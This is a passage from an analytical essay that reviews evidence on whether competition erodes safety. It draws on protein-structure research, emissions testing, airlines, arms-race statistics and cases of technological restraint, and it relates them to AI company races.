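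Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players who tend to copy whichever strategies earn more. At a 10 percent maximum risk, always choosing Unsafe did best. At 60 percent, the best strategy was to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90 percent it was to start with Safe and then do the same. The researchers picked these strategies after seeing how people had played, and the simulation fits the data best when earnings have little influence on which strategies spread. It shows that copying could keep unsafe behaviour going, but it doesn't independently test whether copying had that effect among the people in the experiment.

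The biggest problem for the safety claim is that every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have played without one. Some participants may have chosen Unsafe simply because it paid more in each round. Researchers could test this by having another group play alone for the same prize, with the same risk of losing it.

Fernández Domingos and Han review earlier contest experiments that varied the competition more directly. People often took greater risks when they had little chance of winning or when the winner took most of the reward, although the effect depended on the details of the contest. Those experiments rarely included repeated choices in which taking more risk also led to faster progress, so they are less like an AI race.

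### Hurrying to be first

Scientists often race in the strict sense, because the first team to publish a discovery gets most of the credit. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied this in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The Protein Data Bank, a public database, records when each team collected its data and when it submitted the finished structure. It also records several measures of the structure's quality, such as the finest detail the experiment could detect. Hill and Stein could therefore measure the quality of the work separately from the importance of the topic.

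The researchers could not observe how much competition each team expected, so they estimated how attractive each project looked. They used facts known in advance, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how often other scientists would cite the result. Then they compared projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with projects at the 10th.

About 6 percent of the low-ranked projects were in a race with another team working on the same protein, and the share was 3.8 percentage points higher among high-ranked projects. A typical project took about 21 months, and teams finished the high-ranked ones more than two months sooner than the low-ranked ones. The protein structures they produced were also about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, which is roughly the distance from the middle of a bell-shaped distribution to the bottom quarter.

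Hill and Stein tested whether the lower quality of work on important proteins could be due to those proteins being harder to work with, rather than to competition. They adjusted for the size and complexity of each protein and found almost the same gap. They also looked at structural genomics groups, which receive US federal funding to study a wide variety of proteins and care less about publishing first. These groups published about 20 percent of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80 percent for other scientists. The quality of their work fell less steeply with a protein's importance than other scientists' did, which difficulty alone would not explain.

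Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment in which they described hypothetical projects to scientists from several fields and randomly varied how much competition each project faced. When scientists believed a project was very competitive, they said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. Attractive projects offer bigger rewards and also draw more rivals, so the effects of the two are hard to separate using the database alone. The survey varied competition directly, but it recorded only what scientists expected to do.

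The evidence for lower quality is stronger than the evidence for greater speed. When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, the quality gap narrowed to about half a standard deviation but remained clear. The time saved fell to about a month and a half, too small to distinguish from chance. Some of the difference in speed may therefore come from which scientists choose the most attractive projects.

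The prize for being first does not have to be enormous to have these effects. Hill and Stein (2025) found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that teams beaten to publication received 21 percent fewer citations and were less likely to publish in a top journal. That is a real loss, but the second team still received nearly four-fifths as many citations as the first.

Other scientists later repaired most of the damage by producing better structures of the same proteins. Improving a structure usually means repeating the whole experiment, which typically costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that this extra work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. A release that lets criminals copy a dangerous AI model would be much harder to fix than a weak protein structure.

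### Giving customers what they want

Companies can also take less care because their customers want them to. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. Private businesses such as garages and car dealers run the tests, and the state sets the price, so stations can't compete by charging less. Most drivers want to pass, whatever their car emits. A driver whose car failed was 11 percent less likely to come back the next year, which cost the station future repair work as well as the test fee.

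On average, 93 percent of cars passed. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points in the raw data and 0.09 after adjustments for mileage, model, age and neighbourhood. Since only 7 percent of cars failed, the researchers calculated that one more competitor let through about one in every 100 cars that should have failed. The first competitor had about three times the average effect, and the pass rate kept rising up to about the sixth.

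Stations with many others nearby might test cars in better condition or learn legitimate repair methods from their neighbours. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked at 442 stations that test only their owners' vehicles, such as stations run by city governments and electricity companies. These stations have no outside customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise when there were more stations nearby.

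A difference in the rules for older and newer cars provides further evidence of cheating. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the car's computer, but this also resets several of its self-checks. Cars from 1996 to 2000 could pass with two checks incomplete, while newer cars could have only one, so cheating was easier with the older cars. An extra competitor raised the pass rate of older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on newer ones.

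The pressure was strongest where a station had the most to gain from being lenient. Stations in their first year of business responded to an extra competitor about four times as strongly as established stations did. Competition had almost no effect on the pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations.

Competition improved the service in the eyes of customers, whose cars passed, but the people who breathed the exhaust had no say. Competition can be useful when customers care about a kind of quality that harms nobody else. Bennett and colleagues cite a study by Olivares and Cachon in which car dealers facing more competitors kept more cars in stock. Each additional competitor, up to the eighth, improved the selection, but by less each time. Other researchers found the same pattern in supermarkets, but studies of factories and some other retailers found the opposite.

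A full car park is much easier to judge than a safe product, so these studies are only indirect evidence about safety. Hospitals show how competition could improve safety. Suppose two hospitals receive the same fixed fee for a heart operation and publish reliable death rates. Patients will prefer the hospital where fewer people die, so each hospital has a reason to take more care. Emissions stations also charged fixed prices, but their customers wanted a pass rather than an accurate test. Fixed prices push businesses to compete on quality, but whether this helps the public depends on what customers mean by quality.

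### Financial pressure without more rivals

The effects of financial trouble are easy to mistake for those of competition. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the profits and accidents of 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986. An airline whose operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher had about 7.4 percent fewer accidents the following year. This estimate fell just short of significance at the usual 5 percent level, but the link was stronger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with itself over time. It is therefore unlikely that the link arose only because good managers were better at both profits and safety.

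The link was two to three times as strong for the smaller airlines in the sample and unclear for the largest. Rose suggests that large airlines may be better able to pay for safety in bad years, or that federal inspectors may watch them more closely. In the accident data, the difference between small and large airlines could be due to chance. It was much clearer in reports of less serious incidents, although those reports are less reliable because airlines differ in how much they disclose.

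None of this shows that competition made flying more dangerous. The US government began to deregulate the industry in 1978, letting airlines compete more freely on price and routes. Rose's data show no increase in accident risk afterward. An airline short of cash might cut maintenance even without new competitors, and a profitable one might keep its standards when new competitors arrive.

Worse finances sometimes go with better safety. According to Brigham Young University, a later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. The likelihood of an accident fell by 7 percent for every 10 percent by which an airline missed or exceeded its profit goal. One possible reason is that managers close to a target can reach it with a small saving on safety, while managers far below it cannot.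 To explain why an AI company skipped a test, a researcher would therefore need to know about its finances and targets as well as its rivals.

### How AI compares

Competition improves quality in some of these industries and lowers it in others, depending partly on whether buyers can judge the quality, who suffers if it is poor, and whether the reward goes to whoever is first.

| Setting | Can buyers or users judge quality? | Who bears most of the harm? | Does being first pay? | What happened with more competition? |
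|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein research | Yes, from published scores | Later researchers | Yes | Quality fell |
| Emissions testing | Drivers see only the result they want | The public | Not especially | Testing became more lenient |
| Car dealers | Yes, they can see the stock | The buyer | Not especially | Selection improved |
| Airlines | Only partly | Passengers, crew and the airline | Not especially | No rise in accident risk after deregulation |

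Four industries are too few to measure the effect of each condition separately, but some comparisons are informative. Biologists could see one another's quality scores and still rushed, so good information may not be enough to prevent rushing when the first to finish gets most of the credit. Airline passengers can't inspect an engine, but insurers, crew and federal inspectors can all penalise an unsafe airline, so outside checks may partly make up for what customers can't see.

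AI only partly meets the first condition. A business can test within days whether a model writes good code or makes mistakes in the business's records. It can't easily tell whether the model would help someone design a weapon, or whether the developer tested properly for that risk. Competition is therefore more likely to improve the reliability that customers notice than the testing that prevents rare disasters.

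Outside evaluators could help, but emissions stations were also outside evaluators. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately, which suggests that testers were adjusting results to fit the new limits. If AI companies choose and pay their own evaluators, a strict evaluator could lose work to a lenient one. An evaluator whose income does not depend on the company's approval would be more like the New York stations that tested only their owners' vehicles.

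On the second condition, AI resembles car sales when a model's failure hurts the customer, and emissions testing when it hurts someone else. Some customers may prefer a model with weaker restrictions, just as drivers prefer a lenient test. A large enough disaster would also harm developers, but that risk may not make them careful. Players in the online game bore all the risk themselves and still chose Unsafe more than half the time.

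It is much less clear whether AI meets the third condition. A model usually leads Epoch AI's index for only a few weeks, and a company that releases later can still win customers if switching is easy, so the reward for a single early release looks small. But a lead could be worth more if it attracts investors and researchers, or if a company's best model helps it build the next one sooner. The protein studies also suggest that people will hurry to avoid a fairly modest loss.

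If AI companies behave like emissions stations, they should loosen protections for outsiders before protections for paying customers, and new companies should loosen them more than established ones when competition increases. If companies loosen both kinds equally, or mainly when money is short, competition for customers would be a less convincing explanation for the change.

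## What the record of arms races shows, and how counting rules change it

Arms races between states have left a much smaller record than protein research or emissions testing. One fairly broad count of military disputes between major powers has 257 cases, of which 31 became wars. Political scientists have used counts like this since 1979 to argue about whether arms races lead to war, and have drawn very different conclusions from much the same history.

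According to an old maxim, anyone who wants peace should prepare for war, because two well-armed states would each lose too much by fighting. The opposing view is that an arms build-up deepens mistrust and strengthens politicians who favour force, so the next dispute is more likely to escalate. Each view could be right in some cases, so researchers tried to count how often each outcome occurred.

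### Four counts

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. He fitted a smooth curve to each power's arms spending to find how fast it was rising before the dispute, then multiplied the two powers' growth rates to get a score. Growth rates of 10 and 12 percent a year would give a score of 120, while rates of 2 percent each would give 4. He treated a high score as an arms race. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71.

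Diehl (1983) tried to reproduce this result in a reply with the same main title, *Arms Races and Escalation*. He used serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970, drawn from the Correlates of War project, a long-running academic catalogue of wars and military disputes. After changing the arms-race index and some of the rules for classifying cases, he found that 3 of the 13 disputes preceded by an arms race became wars, compared with 9 of the 73 that were not. His abstract gives the first share as 25 percent rather than 23, a difference that a single dispute could explain.

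Sample (1997) tried to settle the argument in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* by combining different measures of arms races with different lists of disputes. When she applied Diehl's measure to a much longer list of disputes between major powers, 14 of the 53 disputes preceded by an arms race became wars, as did 17 of the 204 without one.

In *Mutual Military Build-Ups and War*, Miller (2025) compiled a newer data set of 2,324 confrontations between rival states, including smaller powers. Of the 95 confrontations that followed a joint build-up, 20 became wars, compared with 180 of the other 2,229.

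The *risk ratio* is the share of disputes that became wars after an arms race, divided by the share that became wars without one. A ratio of 1 means that war was equally common in both groups. The table also gives a 95 percent interval for each ratio, which is roughly the range of true values that fit the count reasonably well.

| Count | Became wars after an arms race | Became wars without one | Risk ratio | 95 percent interval |
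|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | 19 | 6.3 to 60 |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) | 1.9 | 0.6 to 6.0 |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) | 3.2 | 1.7 to 6.0 |
| Miller | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) | 2.6 | 1.7 to 3.9 |

Only Wallace's figure makes war look close to inevitable after an arms race. In the other three counts, roughly three quarters or more of the disputes that followed an arms race did not become wars. But in all four counts, war was more common after an arms race, so none supports the idea that arms races keep the peace.

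Diehl's thirteen cases are too few to support his conclusion that there was no apparent relationship between arms races and war. If 3 of the 13 disputes became wars, an exact 95 percent interval for the underlying rate runs from about 5 to 54 percent. His rate for disputes without an arms race was 12 percent, so his data are consistent with arms races having no effect and with their tripling the risk of war. The interval also includes Sample's 26 percent, so the two counts are compatible even though Diehl and Sample reached opposite conclusions.

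Reclassifying one war can also change Diehl's result considerably. If he had counted one of the nine wars without an arms race as following one, his risk ratio would have risen from 1.9 to 2.6. If he had instead counted one of the three wars that followed an arms race as a war without one, the ratio would have fallen to 1.2. The same changes to Miller's data would move the ratio only between 2.5 and 2.7.

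### Where the differences come from

Wallace never made his index public, and Diehl could not reproduce it, so other researchers could not go through the 28 arms races one by one and say which they disputed. A reader can't tell how much of the ratio of 19 comes from history and how much from Wallace's undisclosed choices.

Multiplying two growth rates can also make one country's build-up look like a race. Suppose two powers each increase their spending by 9 percent a year, which gives a score of 81. If one increases its spending by 40 percent and the other by only 2 percent, the score is 80, almost the same, although one country is arming and the other is hardly responding. Wallace designed the index to be high only when both powers were expanding quickly, but critics found that it could also pick up one-sided build-ups.

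The largest problem was probably that Wallace counted each pair of opposing states in the world wars as a separate case. In 1914, Germany and Austria-Hungary went to war with Russia, France and Britain, which makes six pairs. But these were not six independent tests of whether arms races lead to war, because alliances bound the powers together and the same crisis drew them all in. If that crisis had ended peacefully, probably none of the pairs would have fought that summer.

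Most of the wars in Wallace's count were pairs of countries fighting each other in the two world wars. If 20 of his 23 wars after arms races were such pairs, counting each world war once would leave five wars in ten disputes. The share of these disputes that became wars would fall from 82 to 50 percent, and its 95 percent interval would widen from 63–94 percent to 19–81 percent. The risk ratio would still be about 12, but it would rest on far less evidence.

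Some of these pairs were also poor examples of an arms race leading to war. Wallace included the 1945 war between the Soviet Union and Japan, which had both been fighting other enemies for years. Their military spending was high because of that fighting, so it could hardly have caused the war between them.

However, the world wars do not explain Sample's result. When she removed the disputed pairs, the result changed little, and not in the direction critics expected. Double counting can explain much of Wallace's extreme figure, but not the whole association between arms races and war.

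Diehl and Sample got different ratios mainly because they used different lists of disputes. Among disputes that followed an arms race, similar shares became wars, 23 percent in Diehl's count and 26 percent in Sample's. Among disputes without an arms race, the shares were 12 percent and 8 percent, and this gap accounts for about three quarters of the difference between their ratios. Diehl counted only serious disputes, whereas Sample's longer list probably included more minor ones that were never likely to become wars. The threshold for including a dispute can therefore change how dangerous arms races appear, even if the classification of races and wars stays the same.

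The results also depend on how long after a dispute researchers keep counting wars. Germany and France settled a crisis over Morocco peacefully in 1911 but were at war three years later. Researchers who consider only the outcome of the dispute would record this as peace, while those who include the next five years would record it as war. Sample found that many of the arms races Wallace and Diehl had classed as peaceful were between countries that fought each other within five years. Counting these wars makes arms races look more dangerous, but a fair comparison would also count wars that began within five years of disputes without an arms race.

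### A written rule still needs judgement

Miller's data set is easier to check because its codebook explains what he counted. He based his definition of a joint build-up on *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005). Two rivals qualify if each increases its military spending or personnel by at least 8 percent a year for at least three years, and if historical evidence suggests that they are arming against each other. He counts a confrontation as a war if it killed at least 1,000 people from the two countries.

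Even with this rule, Miller had to judge individual cases. Gibler and colleagues had listed an arms race between China and Japan from 1940 to 1944, but he removed it because the two countries were already at war. He sometimes added a year when one side began arming before the other. He also removed a build-up by Ethiopia and Somalia in the 1970s because the data showed Somalia mobilising for only one year. That removal follows from his rule, but anyone deciding now knows that the two countries went to war in 1977. A researcher who knows the outcome can easily become stricter with cases that don't fit the expected pattern, so it helps to settle the rule before looking at what happened.

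The 2,324 confrontations are not independent tests either. The United States and Cuba alone account for seven between 1960 and 1986. Miller still counts pairs of states, so a single large war can appear several times. The intervals in the table are calculated as if every case were separate evidence, which makes them too narrow by an unknown amount. The interval for Miller's data looks the most precise partly because his list is the longest, but it is probably less precise than it looks.

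### Rivalry could cause both the arming and the war

Even if war were about three times as likely after an arms race, that would not show that arms races cause wars, because countries that expect to fight have a reason to arm. Wallace partly recognised this, concluding that arms races were at least an early warning of war and might also play a central part in causing it. An arms race could be a useful warning even if stopping it would do nothing to prevent the war.

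An invented example shows how large a misleading association could be. Imagine 100 disputes between bitter enemies, of which 30 percent become wars whether or not the two sides have been arming. There are also 400 disputes between countries on better terms, of which 5 percent become wars, again regardless of arming. Bitter enemies are more likely to arm, so arms races come before 60 of their disputes but only 40 of the others. The results would be:

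- after an arms race, 20 of 100 disputes become wars (18 between bitter enemies and 2 between the others);
- without an arms race, 30 of 400 disputes become wars (12 between bitter enemies and 18 between the others).

The shares are 20 and 7.5 percent, a risk ratio of about 2.7. That is close to what Miller found, but in this example arming has no effect on war. The whole association comes from how hostile the countries were to begin with.

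Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, raised this problem in response to Sample. They wanted researchers to find out whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious, meaning that something else caused both. An indirect link might arise if a build-up brought hardliners to power who then chose to fight. To separate these explanations, they called for studies that follow countries over time, include smaller powers and account for several possible causes at once. Sample (1998), in *Furthering the Investigation into the Effects of Arms Buildups*, described their criticism as generally well reasoned, so the two sides agreed on more than the earlier dispute suggests.

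Every pair of countries in Miller's comparison is a strategic rivalry, so the ratio of 2.6 cannot arise merely because rivals both arm and fight more than friendly countries do. But some rivals are much more hostile than others. If the most hostile rivals are the ones that both build up arms and go to war, build-ups would be associated with war even if they had no effect on it.

Studying rivals also lets researchers look for arms races that prevented disputes. Gibler and colleagues point out that earlier studies could not separate this deterrent effect from escalation because of a possible selection effect. Suppose 20 pairs of rivals are in arms races and fear keeps 15 from ever having a dispute. The other five have disputes, and three of those become wars. Among 20 similar pairs without arms races, 15 have disputes and five of those go to war. A researcher who counts disputes will find that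 60 percent led to war after an arms race and 33 percent without one. Counting pairs of rivals instead gives 15 and 25 percent, which makes arms races look safer.

Miller used the definition from Gibler and colleagues but counted confrontations, so his ratio could be misleading in the same way. It describes what happened once two rivals confronted each other, not how many confrontations a build-up prevented or provoked.

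*Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, follows 161 countries over 75 years instead of studying disputes. It compares each country with itself at different times, which removes the effect of permanent conditions such as a hostile neighbour. Benmelech and Monteiro found no significant increase in conflict soon after military spending rose. Ten years after a 12 percent increase in spending, the chance of conflict was about 2 percent lower than average. They argue that the true reduction could be larger, because countries also spend more when they expect a war, which makes spending look more dangerous than it is.

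Most of that reduction came from fewer civil wars, so it is weak evidence about arms races. Benmelech and Monteiro also studied pairs of countries, where the result depended on what they counted as a conflict. When they counted only direct fighting between the two countries, they found no significant effect. When they also counted indirect conflict, such as one country supporting the other's enemies, an 11 percent rise in the pair's combined spending was associated with a 5.3 percent lower chance of conflict ten years later. This part of the study included only 61 conflicts. Combined spending can also rise when only one country is arming, so the finding does not directly contradict Sample's.

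There is therefore fairly good evidence that disputes after arms races become wars more often, probably by a factor closer to two or three than to nineteen. It is much less clear that the arms races cause the additional wars, because hostility could explain a ratio of that size, and counts of disputes leave out any wars that an arms race prevented by preventing a dispute.

### From wars to AI companies

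These ratios don't estimate the danger from an AI race, because the outcome in every count is war, not accidents with new technology or skipped safety tests. Whether two countries fought doesn't show how carefully they built their weapons. The studies therefore provide almost no evidence for the speed claim or the safety claim. They also don't show whether the United States and China are in an arms race, because the researchers began with a definition of an arms race and examined what followed.

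The definition would need to change for AI. Spending growth of 8 percent a year is a reasonable sign of a military build-up in many periods, but in a booming industry two countries could both exceed it without paying attention to each other. A better rule might require that spending rose faster than usual for that rivalry and that each side was responding to the other. Even then, a list of known races would leave out those that governments avoided and might include some that governments wrongly believed were happening.

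The methods used to study arms races carry over to AI better than the numbers do. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether AI companies shorten their safety tests under competitive pressure should write down, before looking at any results, which companies and years to include, how to measure the length of testing, and how recently a rival must have released a stronger model for a launch to count as under pressure.

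Suppose companies shortened their tests before five of twelve launches. If a launch counts as under pressure when a rival released a stronger model in the previous 30 days, a researcher finds shorter tests in 3 of 4 launches under pressure and 2 of the other 8, a risk ratio of 3. With a limit of 90 days, the figures are 4 of 9 and 1 of 3, and the ratio falls to 1.3. Both limits are reasonable, and the companies did the same things in each case.

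The researcher would also have to decide whether the launches were independent. If all three shortened tests under the 30-day rule were responses to the same rival model, they are more like one episode than three, just as the six pairs of states in 1914 were part of one war. Counting them as one would mean that tests were shortened in 1 of 2 episodes under pressure, compared with 2 of 8 launches without pressure, a ratio of 2. To report this honestly, the researcher would give the range from 1.3 to 3, explain which rule produced each figure, and state that all the figures came from the same twelve launches.

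## Which cases are missing from the historical record

Studies of arms races and war start with races that had already begun, so they don't show how often rivals with a good reason to race actually did so. Predicting that AI companies will race because the superpowers raced to build missiles requires knowing how often that happened. Lists of famous races also leave out rivals who considered racing and decided against it, and those rivals may have left only a few memos in an archive.

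A list of known cases could make races look much more common than they were. Suppose 100 pairs of rivals had a chance to race for a new technology, and 20 did. Suppose also that historians know about 18 of those races but only 12 of the 80 cases in which the rivals didn't race. In the 30 known cases, rivals raced 60 percent of the time, three times the true rate.

In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas argues that people remember new weapons and failed treaties, while technologies that nobody built end up in footnotes. People can also misread the cases they know. If a government drops a project because of its risks, later writers may assume that it would never have worked. Even technologies in regular use can be forgotten, and a plan that never left a ministry is much more likely to be. In *Technically Lost*, Maas mentions a medieval Middle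 Eastern printing industry that historians rediscovered only recently.

### Three technologies that people held back

The research group AI Impacts looks for some of these missing cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project covers cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would mainly affect others. The group has investigated geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials.

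Geoengineering means deliberately altering the environment on a large scale to counter climate change. The most widely discussed method is to put particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates a direct cost of $1–10 billion a year and a worldwide benefit of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. But no single actor would receive most of that benefit. A large country might gain about $10 billion a year. A coastal city could protect itself with sea walls for a similar price or less, and an oil company would gain little and risk a backlash.

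Large countries therefore had the most reason to go ahead, but none has tried. They don't know whether the method is safe, and opposition to experiments has kept them from finding out. Until 2006, scientists treated the subject as taboo and published only one or two papers on it a year. Then Crutzen, an editor of a climate journal, broke the taboo, and by 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year. Outdoor tests remained much harder because most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, governments rarely funded research on it, and environmental groups campaigned against individual experiments. Researchers tried to run two outdoor experiments between 2010 and March 2023, but neither took place. This restraint may not last. Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) notes that people increasingly present the technology as a possible emergency remedy.

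AI Impacts (2023) estimates that some countries give up billions or tens of billions of dollars a year, and lose thousands or tens of thousands of lives, by resisting nuclear power. Italy banned nuclear plants, while the United States allowed them but imposed safety rules that, by the group's estimate, made construction ten times as expensive. Local protests grew into national movements, and opponents still cite accidents such as Fukushima. Because countries built fewer plants, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, and the high costs became another reason not to build.

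Restraint in nuclear power can also weaken. The AI Now Institute, an advocacy group, claims in *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* that supporters of new US plants are using talk of an AI race with China to justify looser safety limits.

In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a trial vaccine and then deliberately expose them to the disease. This can test the vaccine much faster than waiting for people to catch the disease by chance. AI Impacts (2023) estimates that faster use of these trials could have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by a few months, saving trillions of dollars and hundreds of thousands or even millions of lives. But researchers ran the first challenge trial of a COVID-19 vaccine only after regulators had approved several vaccines tested in the usual way.

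This is more a case of delay than refusal, because researchers have used challenge trials for dozens of other diseases. AI Impacts attributes the delay to ethical concerns and the incentives of institutional review boards, the committees that approve medical research on people. People will blame a board if a volunteer dies in a trial it approved, but hardly anyone will blame it for deaths that a faster vaccine would have prevented.

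IFP, a think tank that supports challenge trials, cites a review covering 1980 to 2023 that found no deaths and 24 serious adverse events among more than 15,000 participants. That is reassuring about challenge trials in general, but the danger of a new disease was harder to judge in 2020.

### Who would have gained?

AI Impacts has a major doubt about its own cases. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, its summary of the three studies, explains that the total value was enormous but that it is unclear who could have captured it. The temptation may have been closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion. A vaccine that arrives two months sooner saves many lives, but Pfizer or Moderna might have sold about as many doses either way. If so, neither company gave up much by waiting.

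Some evidence supports the other side. AI Impacts estimates that the United States could save tens of billions of dollars a year by replacing coal with nuclear power, and some of those savings would go to whoever made the switch. Governments also explicitly aim to improve public health, so lives saved should count as a gain to them even when no company profits.

These cases are also less useful as evidence about racing, because two of the three technologies offered little reward for arriving first. If one country cooled the planet, its rivals would get the cooling too. A power station produces the same electricity whether or not a neighbouring country built one sooner. Vaccine makers had more reason to hurry, because the first to win approval could win early orders. But a company that infected volunteers without permission would probably have lost the trust of regulators and doctors, so it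 had little to gain by breaking the rules.

The three cases are therefore good evidence that norms and regulation can hold back a valuable technology, but much weaker evidence that rivals will restrain themselves when there is a large prize for coming first and no common rule.

The AI Impacts cases also can't show how often restraint happens. AI Impacts found candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching related writing, then chose promising ones to study. This method leaves out cases in which people gave in to the temptation, just as a list of famous races can leave out cases of restraint.

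### A longer list that needs checking

Maas has collected far more candidate cases of delay, restraint and abandonment, about 160 by his own count, but he says many need "much further analysis". He also says his ratings of how strong the restraint was and how well each case applies to advanced AI are subjective. The notes to a podcast interview with him, *Can we pause AI Development?*, call the collection an incomplete longlist. Some of the candidates may turn out not to be cases of restraint.

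The examples in Verfassungsblog's essay show why it matters to check the reason a weapon was abandoned. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons known as "death dust". The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never carried out. Either could be a case of restraint, or the armed forces might have had little use for the weapon.

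Maas also lists electric cars, which lost their early share of the US market after buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine. But petrol cars could also travel farther before refuelling, so many buyers may have chosen the more useful car. Maas accepts that the real reason is often hard to identify, and that some developers gave up because they thought a technology would cost too much or fail.

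One of his figures is more informative because it includes successes as well as failures. States started or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them, despite the weapon's obvious strategic value. But this count leaves out states that could have built a bomb and never considered it, and it doesn't show how many of the programmes were responses to a rival.

### Racing a rival who wasn't there

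A government can also rush to beat a rival that isn't racing. Belfield (2022) describes two American examples in *Are you really in a race?*, relying mainly on Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb and a memoir by Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear strategist.

The first is the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. They had little direct information about German progress, but German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom, and there seemed to be no reason for Germany to have lost its lead. Albert Einstein and Leo Szilárd urged President Roosevelt to act in a letter of August 1939, and he approved a programme in October 1941.

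In June 1942, Hitler decided against a similar effort. His armaments chief and his physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and other weapons needed the same workers and raw materials. The American project had been running for three years when the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter. He was the only scientist to resign, and officials threatened to deport him if he revealed his reasons. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan that August.

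This is mixed evidence for the speed claim. Fear of a rival seems to have helped start the project, even though the rival soon dropped out. But the project continued after the fear proved groundless, so there were other reasons for it by then. The war with Japan was an obvious one. Researchers who ask only why the project began will therefore find more competitive pressure than those who also ask why it continued.

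The second example is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. American experts believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and might soon be able to destroy most US bombers on the ground. They had some good evidence. The Soviet Union tested an ICBM successfully in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite that October. Two American missile tests failed the same year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". In the summer of 1958, the US Air Force and the CIA predicted that the Soviet Union would almost certainly have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961. The US Army and Navy disagreed, but their views had little influence.

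According to Ellsberg, a secret intelligence estimate in 1961 found that the Soviet Union had four ICBMs, all at one site, while the United States had about forty. The Soviet test had shown that the country could build such missiles, but not how many it was building. By the time the new estimate arrived, the United States had developed and deployed its own ICBMs, and it did not slow down afterwards.

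Belfield thinks it plausible that fear of Germany brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, and that fear of a missile gap brought the ICBM build-up forward by about five years. Both figures are guesses about what would have happened otherwise. The missile figure looks particularly uncertain because his timeline includes an American ICBM test in June 1957, before the first Soviet success. The missile scare probably enlarged and sped up a programme that already existed.

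It is also unclear why the Soviet Union built so few missiles. Belfield describes a decision in 1958 not to build up, while Maas attributes the slow start of the Soviet ICBM force to bureaucratic infighting. A researcher might record the same four missiles as deliberate restraint or as a failed attempt to race.

### Were the fears unreasonable?

In a comment on Belfield's essay, the researcher Christian Ruhl suspected hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a decision by facts nobody knew at the time. If a murderous regime might be building an atomic bomb, waiting for proof could be disastrous. Belfield agreed that both decisions to hurry were defensible when they were made. Ruhl and Belfield also wrote in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) that the American scientists were "surely right" to support the effort in 1942.

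Suppose a government hurries whenever it sees a 10 percent chance that an enemy will get a decisive weapon first. If its estimates are accurate, it will later find nine times out of ten that there was no such danger. Those efforts will look like mistakes even if the policy is sensible. A list of mistaken races therefore can't show that leaders judged the odds badly. The stronger criticism of the American programmes is that they continued after better information arrived.

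Governments also make the opposite mistake and underestimate their rivals. As the Second World War ended, US intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in 1953, according to Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*. The head of the Manhattan Project predicted it would take 20 years, and President Truman thought the Soviets would never build one. They tested one in August 1949, helped by extensive espionage.

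The Soviet biological weapons programme is a more serious warning against assuming that a rival has stopped. President Nixon announced the end of the American programme in November 1969, and in 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned these weapons. The Soviet Union then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Anyone listing cases of restraint in the mid-1970s could easily have included both countries and been wrong about the Soviet Union. Secrecy can therefore hide races as well as exaggerate them, so the lack of a record doesn't prove that there was no programme.

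Belfield counts this as a mistaken race too, because Soviet leaders believed that the Americans were ahead and would cheat. In fact, the United States had given up its biological weapons without waiting for a treaty, and had already destroyed them. But fear of a rival was probably only part of the explanation. Belfield notes that the Soviet programme's own officials, soldiers and factory staff lobbied for it to grow.

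### Starting from the opportunity

In reply to another commenter, Belfield acknowledged that his essay could not show how common mistaken races are. He had not defined the full set of cases, and critics could say that he had chosen his two main examples because of how they turned out. Combining the cases in this table has the same problem.

| Opportunity | Would being first have paid? | Who went ahead? |
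|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, from 2006 | Very little, since everyone shares the cooling | No country |
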